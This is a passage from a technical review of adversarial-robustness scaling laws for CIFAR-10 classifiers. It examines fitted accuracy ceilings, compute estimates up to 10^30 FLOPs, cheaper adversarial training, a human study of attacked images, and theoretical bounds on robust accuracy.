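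An error of 0.03 in the floor of the robust loss would move the ceiling by 2.2 points. The actual standard error could be larger than 0.03, because the robustness fit has only 28 runs, which cover a factor of 53 in model size and 20 in dataset size, while the language-model study covered factors of more than 200 and about 100. It could also be smaller, because Bartoldson and colleagues had the exact losses, while Besiroglu and colleagues had to read theirs from the colours of points in a published plot, with a precision of about 0.01.

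A published interval can also be badly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent $a$, which determines how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that the narrow one would have required around 600,000 training runs. The original optimiser had stopped too early on each resampled dataset, so the fitted values barely moved from where they started. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check and got a width of 0.045, close to Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.05. It also found that starting every new fit from the final values of the first one produces an interval that is much too narrow.

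Someone with access to the training results could run a bootstrap for the robustness law with fairly little compute, since it needs no new training. The official code for *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (Bartoldson, 2024) has an open licence and supports deriving the scaling laws. It would also help to look at the fits with nearly the lowest error, since the usual procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), returns only the best one. If some of the other fits from Bartoldson and colleagues' 3,125 starting points had almost the same error but very different floors, that would be direct evidence that the runs don't determine the ceiling.

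### Curves that change slope

A confidence interval would cover only the uncertainty within one formula. The true curve might also change its slope beyond the data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves with such breaks. For a curve with one break, it amounts to

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}\,\big(1+(x/d)^{1/f}\big)^{c_1 f}}$$

Here $y$ is the loss or error, $x is the quantity that grows, such as the number of training images, and $a$ is the floor. On logarithmic axes, the part above the floor first falls with slope $c_0$. At $x = d$, the break, the slope changes by $c_1$, and a smaller $f$ makes the change more sudden. Each further break adds another such factor to the denominator. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor, like the one Approach 2 uses for each of its terms.

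Caballero and colleagues fitted several formulas to smaller runs and tested them on larger ones. Their broken law gave the best predictions for 69 per cent of the image-classification tasks, compared with 4 per cent for the power law with a floor. They report that it also accurately predicted held-out results for adversarial training, with models trained against 30-step PGD and tested against 20-step PGD. This shows that a broken law can describe robustness, but it doesn't locate any break on CIFAR-10.

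The image-classification results count less against Approach 2 than they seem to, because they measure error rates after a model has moved to a new dataset, whereas Approach 2 predicts a loss on the kind of images the model was trained to classify. Caballero and colleagues also predicted the test loss of five language models, which is a closer comparison. For these, the power law with a floor had typical errors of 0.03 to 0.17 per cent, nearly as small as the broken law's and in one case smaller. A power law without a floor had errors 10 to 22 times as large. These results support Bartoldson and colleagues' decisions to fit the loss instead of the accuracy and to include a floor.

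Other work also supports including a floor. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) found that a formula with a floor consistently predicted held-out larger runs better than a formula without one, and that errors and confidence intervals shrank as more runs were added to the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

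But a break beyond the largest run is a problem for any formula. Caballero and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Its curve becomes much steeper at around 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415. They conclude that there is currently no way to predict performance after a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

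Approach 3 in fact contains a break. Write $q$ for its quality term, $(Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}$. The part of the formula that depends on the number of images can then be rearranged as

$$\left(\frac{B}{D}+q\right)^{\beta} = \left(\frac{B}{D}\right)^{\beta}\left(1+\frac{D}{B/q}\right)^{\beta}$$

This is Caballero and colleagues' formula with a single gradual break at $D = B/q$, where the slope changes from $\beta$ to zero. For the best generator, the break comes at about 1.3 billion images, more than twice as many as any model in the study saw. Bartoldson and colleagues could fit the break only because it comes much earlier for poor generators. Approach 2 has no such break, which accounts for most of the difference between the two approaches' ceilings of 84 and 79 per cent for the best available images. If the best generator's images don't behave like a better version of the poor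 generators' images, the break could be somewhere else or not exist.

### What agreement between the approaches can show

Bartoldson and colleagues' best reply to these doubts is that their results don't depend on a single fit. They report that all three approaches lead to similar conclusions, that Approach 2 predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit, and that models trained at the recommended sizes set new records.

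The agreement is good on how to divide compute between model size and data, but much weaker on how far the loss can fall. For images from PFGM++, the second-best generator, the study lists each approach's predicted loss at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of the largest model:

| Approach | Predicted loss at $10^{25}$ FLOPs | Robust accuracy by the straight line (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
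| Approach 1 | 0.50 | 88 |
| Approach 2 | 0.61 | 80 |
| Approach 3 | 0.63 | 79 |

Approach 1 has no floor, and its prediction is already below the floor of 0.56 that Approach 2 gives for the same images, so the three approaches can't all be right about the limit. The evidence for including a floor is a good reason to trust Approach 1 least when extrapolating this far, but then any agreement is between only two approaches.

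Those two are not independent, because they share most of their training runs. With perfect images their formulas also have the same form, so a mistake in that form would affect both floors. For Approach 3, the optimiser started only from floors of 0.5 and 0.6 and ended at 0.52. If it stopped early, as some of the other fitted values suggest, the agreement with 0.48 partly reflects the choice of starting points. This objection applies less to Approach 2, because its starting values nearest to 0.48 were 0.37 and 0.61, so the optimiser must have moved the floor considerably.

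The held-out runs are stronger evidence, but they test predictions only near the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a scaling law by how well it predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will use it. Bartoldson and colleagues' laws do well by this standard for choosing the size of the next model, but no run comes close to testing the ceiling. For the WideResNet-94-16, Approach 2 predicts 73.6 per cent and Approach 3 predicts 73.0, while the alternative data exponents of 0.15 and 0.31 give 74.2 and 73.2. All four predictions are within 2 points of the model's probable accuracy under PGD, but the ceilings from the same four fits, for the same images, range from 79 to 90 per cent.

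A larger run could distinguish between these forecasts. For the same network trained on 10 billion different images of the best generator's quality, which would take 20 times as much compute as the original run, Approach 3 predicts 74.6 per cent accuracy under PGD and Approach 2 predicts 76.5. With exponents of 0.15 and 0.31, Approach 2 predicts 78.2 and 75.1. These differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. A result near 78 per cent would suggest that today's images allow a ceiling close to 90 per cent, while a result below 75 would support the quality bottleneck and a ceiling of about 79.

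## How much compute the fits say is needed

Under the Approach 2 law, 80 per cent robust accuracy would take about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs with the best images that generators can now produce. That is nearly 5,000 times the compute used for the best model by Bartoldson and colleagues, but less than 2 per cent of that used in the largest known AI training run. The law predicts that no amount of compute would achieve 85 per cent with the same images. The well-known figure of $10^{30}$ FLOPs assumes perfect images and comes from a nearly flat part of the curve, so it is not a definite estimate of the compute needed for any particular accuracy.

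### The cost of each target

Finding the cost of a target means running the forecast backwards. For 80 per cent accuracy with the best available images (an FID of 1.65), the steps are:

1. The straight line between loss and accuracy gives the loss the model must reach: $(1.2575 - 0.80)/0.7496 = 0.610$.
2. The floor for these images is 0.561, so model size and data together may add only 0.049.
3. At the best split, the model-size term makes up $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or 49 per cent, of this amount. The two terms are therefore 0.0241 and 0.0252.
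4. The model size is $N = (6.69/0.0241)^{1/0.24}$, or about 15 billion parameters.
5. The dataset size is $D = (7.53/0.0252)^{1/0.23}$, or about 58 billion images.
6. The cost rule gives $7822 \times N \times D \approx 7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs.

The model would have about 40 times as many parameters as the best existing one and would train on more than 100 times as many images. The next table repeats the calculation for other targets. Its values are approximate because they are calculated from the published fit parameters, which are rounded.

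| Robust accuracy under PGD (per cent) | FLOPs, best available images (FID 1.65) | FLOPs, perfect images (FID 0) | Saving from perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 30 times |
| 80 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²¹ | 1,200 times |
| 82 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²² | 130,000 times |
| 85 | unreachable | 3 × 10²⁴ | – |
| 88 | unreachable | 10²⁸ | – |
| 90.46 (estimated human accuracy) | unreachable | unreachable | – |

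The compute needed rises steeply near the ceiling. With the available images, going from 75 to 80 per cent multiplies it by about 1,500, and going from 80 to 82 per cent multiplies it by about another 760. This is because compute scales as the loss above the floor raised to the power of about $-8.5$. Near the ceiling, little of that loss is left, so each further point removes a larger share of it.

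Better images can greatly reduce the compute needed. At 80 per cent robust accuracy, the lower floor for perfect images would by itself cut the compute by a factor of about 3,900. Approach 2 also gives perfect images a larger data constant, which reduces that factor to 1,200. An FID of 1.0 would cut the compute by a factor of about 23. All these savings depend on the quality formula below an FID of 1.65, where it is untested.

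The table is also sensitive to small errors. Because the floor is rounded to two digits, the 80 per cent entry for available images could be anywhere between $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $2 \times 10^{25}$. To score 80 per cent under AutoAttack, a model would need about 81 per cent under PGD, which takes about 15 times as much compute. But the law's predictions for the largest model were about a point too low, and with an error of that size at 80 per cent, the compute needed would be about an eighth of the table's figure.

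The choice of fit matters little for easy targets and a great deal for hard ones:

| Target (per cent) and images | Approach 2 | Approach 2 with the excluded runs restored | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, best available | 5 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²² |
| 80, best available | 7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | unreachable |
| 80, perfect | 6 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²² |
| 85, perfect | 3 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
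| 88, perfect | 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁹ | unreachable |

Restoring the 12 small-model runs lowers the ceiling by less than a point but multiplies the estimated compute needed to reach 88 per cent by about 50. Approach 3, whose figures are especially rough, multiplies the estimate for 85 per cent by about 2,000. Any compute estimate for a target within a few points of the ceiling seems to be uncertain by orders of magnitude.

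### The estimate of 10^30 FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. With the fit's rounded constants, the best model for that budget has about 2.8 trillion parameters and is trained on 45 trillion perfect images. Its predicted accuracy is about 88.7 per cent, 1.7 points below the human estimate of 90.46.

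More compute would not close this gap, because the curve's ceiling is 89.8 per cent. Rounding of the floor to 0.48 can't explain the gap either. The floor would have to be below 0.471 for the curve to reach the human figure, and the lowest value that rounds to 0.48 is 0.475, which gives a ceiling of 90.1 per cent. "Reaching human performance" therefore has to mean getting close to it.

The answer then depends on how close is close enough:

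| Distance below the ceiling for perfect images | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 point | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Half a point | 6 × 10³² |

The headline figure of $10^{30}$ is the compute needed to get within about one point of the ceiling. The estimate would be hundreds of times lower for a gap of two points and hundreds of times higher for half a point, so $10^{30}$ is best treated as a rough order of magnitude for where the curve almost stops rising.

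Bartoldson and colleagues translate this amount of compute into about 3,000 years on 25,000 MI300 or H100 GPUs, using TF32, a reduced-precision format for matrix arithmetic. That figure requires each GPU to perform about 420 trillion operations per second without interruption, which is about 85 per cent of the H100's peak rate of about 495 trillion in this format. At 40 per cent of the peak, which is more realistic for a long training run, the same work would take about 6,400 years. Switching to 16-bit numbers could halve the time, provided that adversarial training worked equally well with them.

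The 25,000 GPUs are also a modest cluster by current standards. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, the largest data centre in August 2024 had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, the record has since doubled every seven months, and the largest known site now has the power of about 700,000. At the same rate per GPU, that site would need about 107 years for the job.

### Compared with the largest training runs

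The largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. The next table compares the targets with this run and with the headline estimate's 25,000 GPUs, running at the same near-peak rate.

| Target (per cent) and images | FLOPs | Compared with Grok 4 | Time on 25,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, best available | 5 × 10²¹ | 1/100,000 | 7 minutes |
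| 80, best available | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1/70 | 8 days |
| 85, perfect | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1/200 | 3 days |
| 88, perfect | 10²⁸ | 24 times | 36 years |
| 88.7, perfect (the headline) | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times | 3,000 years |

A university group with a good cluster could easily supply the compute for the first row, which is about 3,000 GPU-hours at this rate, or perhaps twice that in practice. The best existing model has probably almost reached 75 per cent accuracy under PGD.

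Reaching 80 per cent with available images is feasible for a large AI company, so "impractical" is too strong a word in that case. Epoch AI notes that training Llama-3 70B, an open language model, took just under $10^{25}$ FLOPs, slightly more than this target needs. Most academic researchers, though, could not get the 4.5 million GPU-hours required.

A FLOP count also leaves out practical obstacles. At the batch size of 2,048 used for the larger datasets, 58 billion images require 28 million parameter updates, and each update requires ten sequential attack steps. Keeping thousands of GPUs busy would require much larger batches. Nobody has shown that these work equally well for this kind of training, and Bartoldson and colleagues tuned their settings only for datasets of up to 300 million images.

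The count also leaves out the compute needed to generate the images. At the speed Wang and colleagues reported for the EDM generator, 58 billion images would take about 500,000 hours on A100s, an older type of GPU. That is small compared with the training, but for the 75 per cent target, generating 1.4 billion images would take about 12,000 A100-hours, a significant part of the total.

Image quality, rather than compute, is the obstacle to reaching 85 per cent. With perfect images, training would take less than half as much compute as the 80 per cent model, but no generator can make such images. Under Approach 2, even a run the size of Grok 4's would reach only about 81.5 per cent with the images available now, compared with about 87.2 per cent with perfect images.

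A training run large enough to reach 88 per cent may become possible within a few years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOPs would likely be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The 88 per cent target needs about a seventeenth of that compute. In *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, Epoch AI also expected growth to continue until the end of the decade, and listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

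The headline run of $10^{30}$ FLOPs would still be five times the size of the largest run in the 2024 projection. But training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and simple extrapolation at that rate puts a $10^{30}$ FLOP run in 2030, nearly five years after Grok 4. That rate may not last, however. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Its *AI scaling* page also reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

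Moving data between chips also limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that present technology could efficiently complete a run of at most $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOPs in three months. The 88 per cent run would fit just under this limit, while the headline run would need 50 times as much compute as the limit allows. The estimate is for large training runs in general, and the limit could be different for adversarial training of WideResNets.

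Even a national project wouldn't be enough for the headline run of $10^{30}$ FLOPs. Epoch AI calculated that spending 244 billion dollars a year for three years, about the share of GDP that the United States spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme, would pay for a 100-day run of about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOPs. That is an eighth of $10^{30}$, though about ten times the compute needed to reach 88 per cent. "Impractical" therefore still describes the $10^{30}$ run. It also describes reaching 88 per cent today, and probably will in 2030, because it is hard to imagine anyone spending tens of billions of dollars on CIFAR-10.

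### Smaller models for slightly more compute

Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that a half-size model needs only about 10 per cent more training compute rests on a formula for the extra images that keep the predicted loss unchanged. If the model is $\omega_N$ times the optimal size, the dataset must be $\omega_D$ times the optimal size:

$$\omega_D = \left(1 - (\omega_N^{-\alpha} - 1)\,\frac{A\,N^{*-\alpha}}{B'\,D^{*-\beta}}\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

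The fraction compares the loss due to limited model size with the loss due to limited data. It equals $\beta/\alpha$, or 0.96, at the best split, so the trade-off between model size and data is the same for every compute budget and image quality.

Halving the model raises the model-size term by 18 per cent, and compensating for that takes 2.29 times as many images. With half the parameters and 2.29 times the images, training compute rises by 14 per cent instead of 10. The difference probably comes from rounding or from reading the value off a plot.

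By the same formula, a model a quarter of the optimal size needs about twice as much compute as the optimal model to reach the same loss. A model smaller than about 5 per cent of the optimal size cannot reach that loss with any amount of data, because the model-size term alone exceeds the gap between the target loss and the floor.

Halving the model saves half a forward pass per image, so the savings offset the extra training compute only if people use the model a lot. It must classify about 8 times as many images as the optimal training set contains, which is about 450 billion images for the 80 per cent model. If the increase in training compute is 10 per cent, the multiple is about 5.

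Small models could be a worse choice than this suggests, for two reasons. Halving the model makes it more like the small models trained on large datasets that the fit left out. The extra images also have to be new and of the same quality, and they would help less under Approach 3's quality bottleneck.

### Cheaper adversarial training

Each training image takes 27 forward passes, 20 of them for the ten-step attack. Using a single-step attack instead would reduce the total to 9, a threefold saving. Even if adversarial training took as little compute as ordinary training, the saving would be only ninefold.

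Such a saving improves accuracy less as a model approaches the ceiling. With available images, making training nine times more compute-efficient would raise the accuracy from a given amount of compute by about 2.3 points at the scale of the best existing model, but by only about 0.8 points at the scale of the 80 per cent model.

Single-step training is also prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero within a few epochs, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the attack's fixed step size. The network learns to resist changes of exactly that size but remains vulnerable to some other sizes.

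Teymourian and colleagues' method compares two gradients that training computes anyway, one from before the attack step and one from after it. The gradients are similar when the loss surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped. When they start to differ, the method shortens the next attack step. It also draws a random step size for each pixel value. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a small network trained this way kept 35.54 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.42 per cent for one trained with the plain single-step attack. On CIFAR-10, the method almost always used the largest permitted step, which suggests that adapting the step size matters less there. Teymourian and colleagues treat the robustness achieved by multi-step training, which is slower, as an upper bound for single-step methods, so they don't expect their method to exceed it.

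Measured savings on CIFAR-10 are mostly smaller than the theoretical maximum:

- **A single-step attack.** *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists 1,824 seconds of training and 48.64 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for the fastest of its best methods, against 7,027 seconds and 50.49 per cent for multi-step training with weight averaging. This is 3.9 times faster, at a cost of 1.85 points.
- **Attacking only selected images.** *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) reports 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, with comparable robustness. The paper describes this as a nearly twofold reduction, but it is about 1.3-fold.
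- **Starting with ordinary training.** *Ignition Phase* (2025) replaces the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones, which take less than a sixth as long. This reduces training time by 8 to 25 per cent.

Under the scaling law, a 25 per cent saving in compute is worth about a third of a point at the scale of the best existing model, if robustness does not fall. The single-step result is harder to judge because the method also loses accuracy. The same 1.85-point loss at that scale would cancel the saving, since stopping at the lower accuracy with the usual ten-step attack would reduce compute by a factor of about 4.2. At 80 per cent accuracy, accepting that loss with the ten-step attack would reduce compute by a factor of about 30, so the single-step method would be a bad choice. It is unclear whether the loss would stay the same size, as these comparisons involve much less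 accurate models.

### Which changes could raise the ceiling

In the fitted law, a method that achieves the same result with fewer operations shifts the whole curve towards lower compute but doesn't change the loss floor. Examples are fast attacks, selective attacks, and starting with ordinary training. Halving the model's size doesn't shift the curve. The smaller model reaches the same loss with slightly more training compute and needs less compute to run.

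Better images can both reduce the compute needed and raise the robustness ceiling, because the loss floor in the fits depends on FID. Bartoldson and colleagues also call for better architectures and training algorithms, which could have either effect. Their fits can't show which, since every run used a WideResNet and nearly the same recipe. To find out, researchers would have to train a new method at several model sizes and see whether its advantage persists as the models approach the old ceiling or shrinks, as it would if the method only saved compute.

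## Whether the attacked images themselves limit accuracy

A ceiling below 100 per cent would make sense if attacks could change some images so much that their labels no longer fit. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues had people classify the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people would classify 90.46 per cent of all attacked test images correctly, close to the fitted ceiling of 89.8 per cent. The study shows fairly convincingly that changes within the 8/255 limit can alter what people see. But human accuracy does not limit what a classifier can achieve, and the two figures may well be close by coincidence.

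### The human study

AutoAttack fooled the best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, each classified all of these attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the unmodified versions, for a total of 5,258 images each. They worked on a web page in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days.

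On average, the people labelled about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64 per cent, while GPT-4 labelled 1,160 correctly, or 44 per cent. The people's average accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the unmodified ones, and every person's accuracy fell by at least 21 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer recognisably shows an object of its labelled class. Because some correct answers are lucky guesses, they counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four raters chose the right label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

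For 39 per cent of the invalid images (about 280), the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. In the published examples of these "deceptive" images, a cat looks like a bird and a horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images are "ambiguous" and show no clear object.

The paper also describes roughly 10 per cent of the attacked images as invalid, but 727 images are only 7.3 per cent of the test set. The 10 per cent figure is the average person's estimated error rate, which also includes mistakes on valid images.

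### How the 90.46 per cent is calculated

Nobody looked at the other 7,371 attacked images, the ones the model classified correctly. The estimate assumes that people would get all of them right:

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} = 90.46\ \text{per cent}$$

So more than four fifths of the correct answers in this figure are the model's own. The next table shows how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

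| Choice | Estimated accuracy on all attacked images (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Average person, all 7,371 other images right (published) | 90.46 |
| Average person, 99 per cent of the other images right | 89.7 |
| Average person, 97 per cent of the other images right | 88.2 |
| GPT-4, all other images right | 85.31 |
| Every valid image counts as right, and all other images right | 92.7 |

The assumption about the 7,371 images can only overstate the average person's score, and the paper describes such figures as upper bounds on average human performance. The last row instead counts an image as correct if the raters as a group recognised it, which is arguably a better test of whether the object is still visible.

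### Weak points of the estimate

People found many of the images hard even without an attack. The published drop of 25 per cent implies that they got 85 to 89 per cent of the unmodified versions right, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. Each person therefore made 300 to 400 errors on the unmodified versions, compared with about 950 on the attacked ones. Under the same assumption about the other 7,371 images, people would score 96 to 97 per cent on the full unmodified test set. The attack therefore accounts for a drop of about 6 points, and the rest of the human error comes from difficult photographs and careless answers.

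The model's clean accuracy is 93.68 per cent, so it misclassifies 632 test images before any attack. These make up about a quarter of the 2,629 images in the study. The validity rule does not check whether people could recognise the unmodified images, so some of the 727 images may have been unrecognisable from the start, which would not be surprising at 32 by 32 pixels.

Some of the invalid images probably still contain traces of the original object. The published averages imply that one of the four raters chose the right label, with low confidence, for about 300 of the 727. If all four had guessed at random, this would have happened for only about 170.

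There were only three raters, and they were not independent of the research. They knew that the images were attacked, since the web page was headed "Guess the perturbed image!", and they could see a running score. They classified the attacked images before the unmodified ones, so practice may have improved their results on the unmodified ones. One unusual rater could also shift the overall estimate, which would have risen by 0.9 points if one of them had scored 10 points higher on the 2,629 images. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters as a limitation and put some of the images into a public online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

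A more basic problem is that AutoAttack generated these images to fool one model. Robust accuracy measures a classifier's performance under an attack on that classifier, and nobody ran an equivalent attack on the people. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures don't represent how people would do under such an attack. The figures measure only how often the right class is still visible in images made to fool the model.

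The estimate would also change with the model. If people always recognised 64 per cent of the images that fooled a model, the same calculation would put human accuracy at about 85 per cent for a model with 60 per cent robust accuracy and about 93 per cent for a model with 80 per cent. The share that people recognise probably changes too, because attacks on more robust models seem to fool people more often.

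### Other evidence that attacks fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues describe earlier work as supporting the idea that small changes to an image can alter human perception. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that attacks on networks without robust training fooled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues reported in 2023 that small changes could fool people on high-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. People were easier to fool when the attacked network had been robustly trained.

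A plausible explanation is that an ordinary network reacts to faint patterns that people ignore, so an attacker can fool it without changing anything people would notice. A robust network ignores many of these patterns too, so the attacker has to change the features that people also use to recognize, for example, a horse. If this is right, invalid images should become a larger share of the remaining failures as models improve.

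These studies used different images and limits, so together they can't show how often an attack of 8/255 makes a CIFAR-10 image invalid. The only direct estimate comes from the 727 images in the 2024 study.

### The benchmark without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This leaves 9,273 images, of which the model classifies 7,371 correctly:

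| | All 10,000 images (per cent) | 9,273 valid images (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46 | 96.46 |
| Difference (points) | 16.75 | 16.97 |

Removing the 727 invalid images raises both the model's score and the human estimate by almost 6 points, so the gap between them hardly changes. The human estimate rises because people recognised only about 100 of these images on average. Most of the model's failures are on images that people can still recognise.

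The revised score also can't replace the one on the leaderboard. This model got all 727 images wrong, so removing them was bound to raise its score. An attack on another model would change the same photographs differently, so it might leave some of the 727 recognisable and make others invalid, including some of the 7,371 that nobody checked. A fair comparison would need new human ratings for every model.

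### Why the match with the fitted ceiling may be a coincidence

Bartoldson and colleagues treat the closeness of 90.46 and about 90 per cent as support for the fitted ceiling. The human study supports the general idea that benchmark accuracy could level off below 100 per cent, but it provides much less support for the particular number.

The fitted ceiling and the human figure measure different things. The ceiling is an extrapolation to an infinitely large model with unlimited perfect data, and does not involve human perception. The human figure comes from a study that did not examine model size or data. It describes how people did on images that fooled one existing model, and counts every image that model got right as correct for people too.

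The ceiling for perfect images also varies by several points depending on the fit and on how loss is converted to accuracy, and the human estimate ranges from about 85 to 93 per cent in the table above. With ranges this wide, a match within a point is not very surprising.

If invalid images caused the ceiling, the natural comparison would be with the share of images that remain valid, which is 92.7 per cent, about 3 points above the fitted ceiling. It is also unclear why a classifier's limit should equal a person's, since an image that confuses people may still contain enough information in its pixel values for a classifier to identify the original object. Some evidence suggests that human-like perception and robustness are only loosely connected. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel) compared 144 ImageNet models and found that average similarity to human behaviour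 explained at most 6 per cent of the variation in robust accuracy. Its attacks used limits of 1/255 or less, though, so the images probably stayed easy for people to recognise.

### Distances between the classes

Mathematical results about the dataset suggest that changes of up to 8/255 are too small to make perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10 impossible. An attack makes perfect accuracy impossible if it can turn two images with different labels into the same image, because the classifier can then be right about only one of them. With a limit of 8 steps per pixel value, this can happen only if the two originals differ by at most 16 steps in every value.

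Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched CIFAR-10 for such pairs. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 steps out of 255. The closest test and training images with different labels were 0.220 apart, or about 56 steps. Both distances are more than three times the 16 steps an attacker would need.

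They then proved that classes this far apart allow a perfectly robust classifier, which assigns each input the class of the nearest known image. An attack moves a training image at most 8 steps from its original. The original is at least 54 steps from every training image of another class, so the attacked image is still at least 46 steps from them, and the classifier always chooses correctly.

This proof covers only the images used in the calculation. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution of possible images, although they expect close pairs to be rare. They take their results to show that current training methods, rather than the data, make it hard to combine accuracy with robustness. One of their adversarially trained networks correctly classified about 93 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5 per cent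 of attacked test images, the same kind of gap that Schmidt and colleagues found. The attacked training images therefore still contained enough information for the network to fit nearly all the labels.

These distances are weaker evidence about new images than they appear. A large difference in just one of 3,072 values puts two photographs far apart by this measure, and almost any two photographs have one. Images of the same class can be just as far apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that classes can be well separated even though an image lies closer to one from another class than to any from its own. If a new photograph were like this, a rule that labels it by the nearest known image would give the wrong answer. The dataset is therefore too sparse to show whether some possible photograph of a horse nearly coincides with one of a dog.

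Class separation is also a poor guide to how much to alter images during training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) studied corrupted images rather than deliberate attacks. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy was highest when the alterations were less than a fifth as large as the paper's measure of class separation would suggest.

### Lower bounds calculated from the data

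A classifier can't be right about two identical images with different labels, and this also gives a way to calculate the lowest possible error. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) did this for two-class problems in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and the attacker can make 10 separate cat-dog pairs identical. Any classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong, so it makes at least 10 errors in 200, or 5 per cent. The best bound comes from finding as many such pairs as possible without using any image twice. Bhagoji et al. proved that some classifier achieves this error, so the bound can't be improved.

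With more than two classes, the best possible accuracy depends on which larger groups of images an attacker can make identical, as well as which pairs. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the calculation to include these groups. For example, suppose there are three equally likely images, one each of a cat, a dog and a deer. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but never all three, a classifier can guess between the two candidates and be right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the best possible accuracy falls to a third.

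For every such group, the classifier's chances of correctly classifying its members can add up to at most 1. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, the best possible robust accuracy is

$$\max_q \; p^{\top}q \quad \text{subject to} \quad q \ge 0,\quad Bq \le 1$$

Here $p$ lists how likely each image is, and $q$ lists the chance of classifying each one correctly under attack. Each row of $B$ marks a group of images that the attacker can make identical. An image that the attacker can't make identical to any other forms a group by itself, so its entry in $q$ can be 1.

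No two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are within 16 steps of each other, so an attacker limited to 8/255 cannot make any such pair identical. The best possible accuracy on the training set is therefore 100 per cent. An attacker would need a limit of about 27/255 to make even one such pair identical. Yang and colleagues likewise report that earlier calculations of this kind gave a lowest possible error of zero for standard datasets and typical limits.

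Trained models fall far short of this. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between robust classifiers and the best possible result grew as the attack limit increased, especially on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues found a much larger gap with several classes than with two. These results show that the CIFAR-10 images and labels, taken as given, don't limit accuracy at 8/255, but they can't rule out a limit for classifiers that have to learn from examples.

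### The Bayes-error bound

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate a low maximum of 67.49 per cent for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof guarantees the right answer under every allowed change, so it can't be higher than true robust accuracy.

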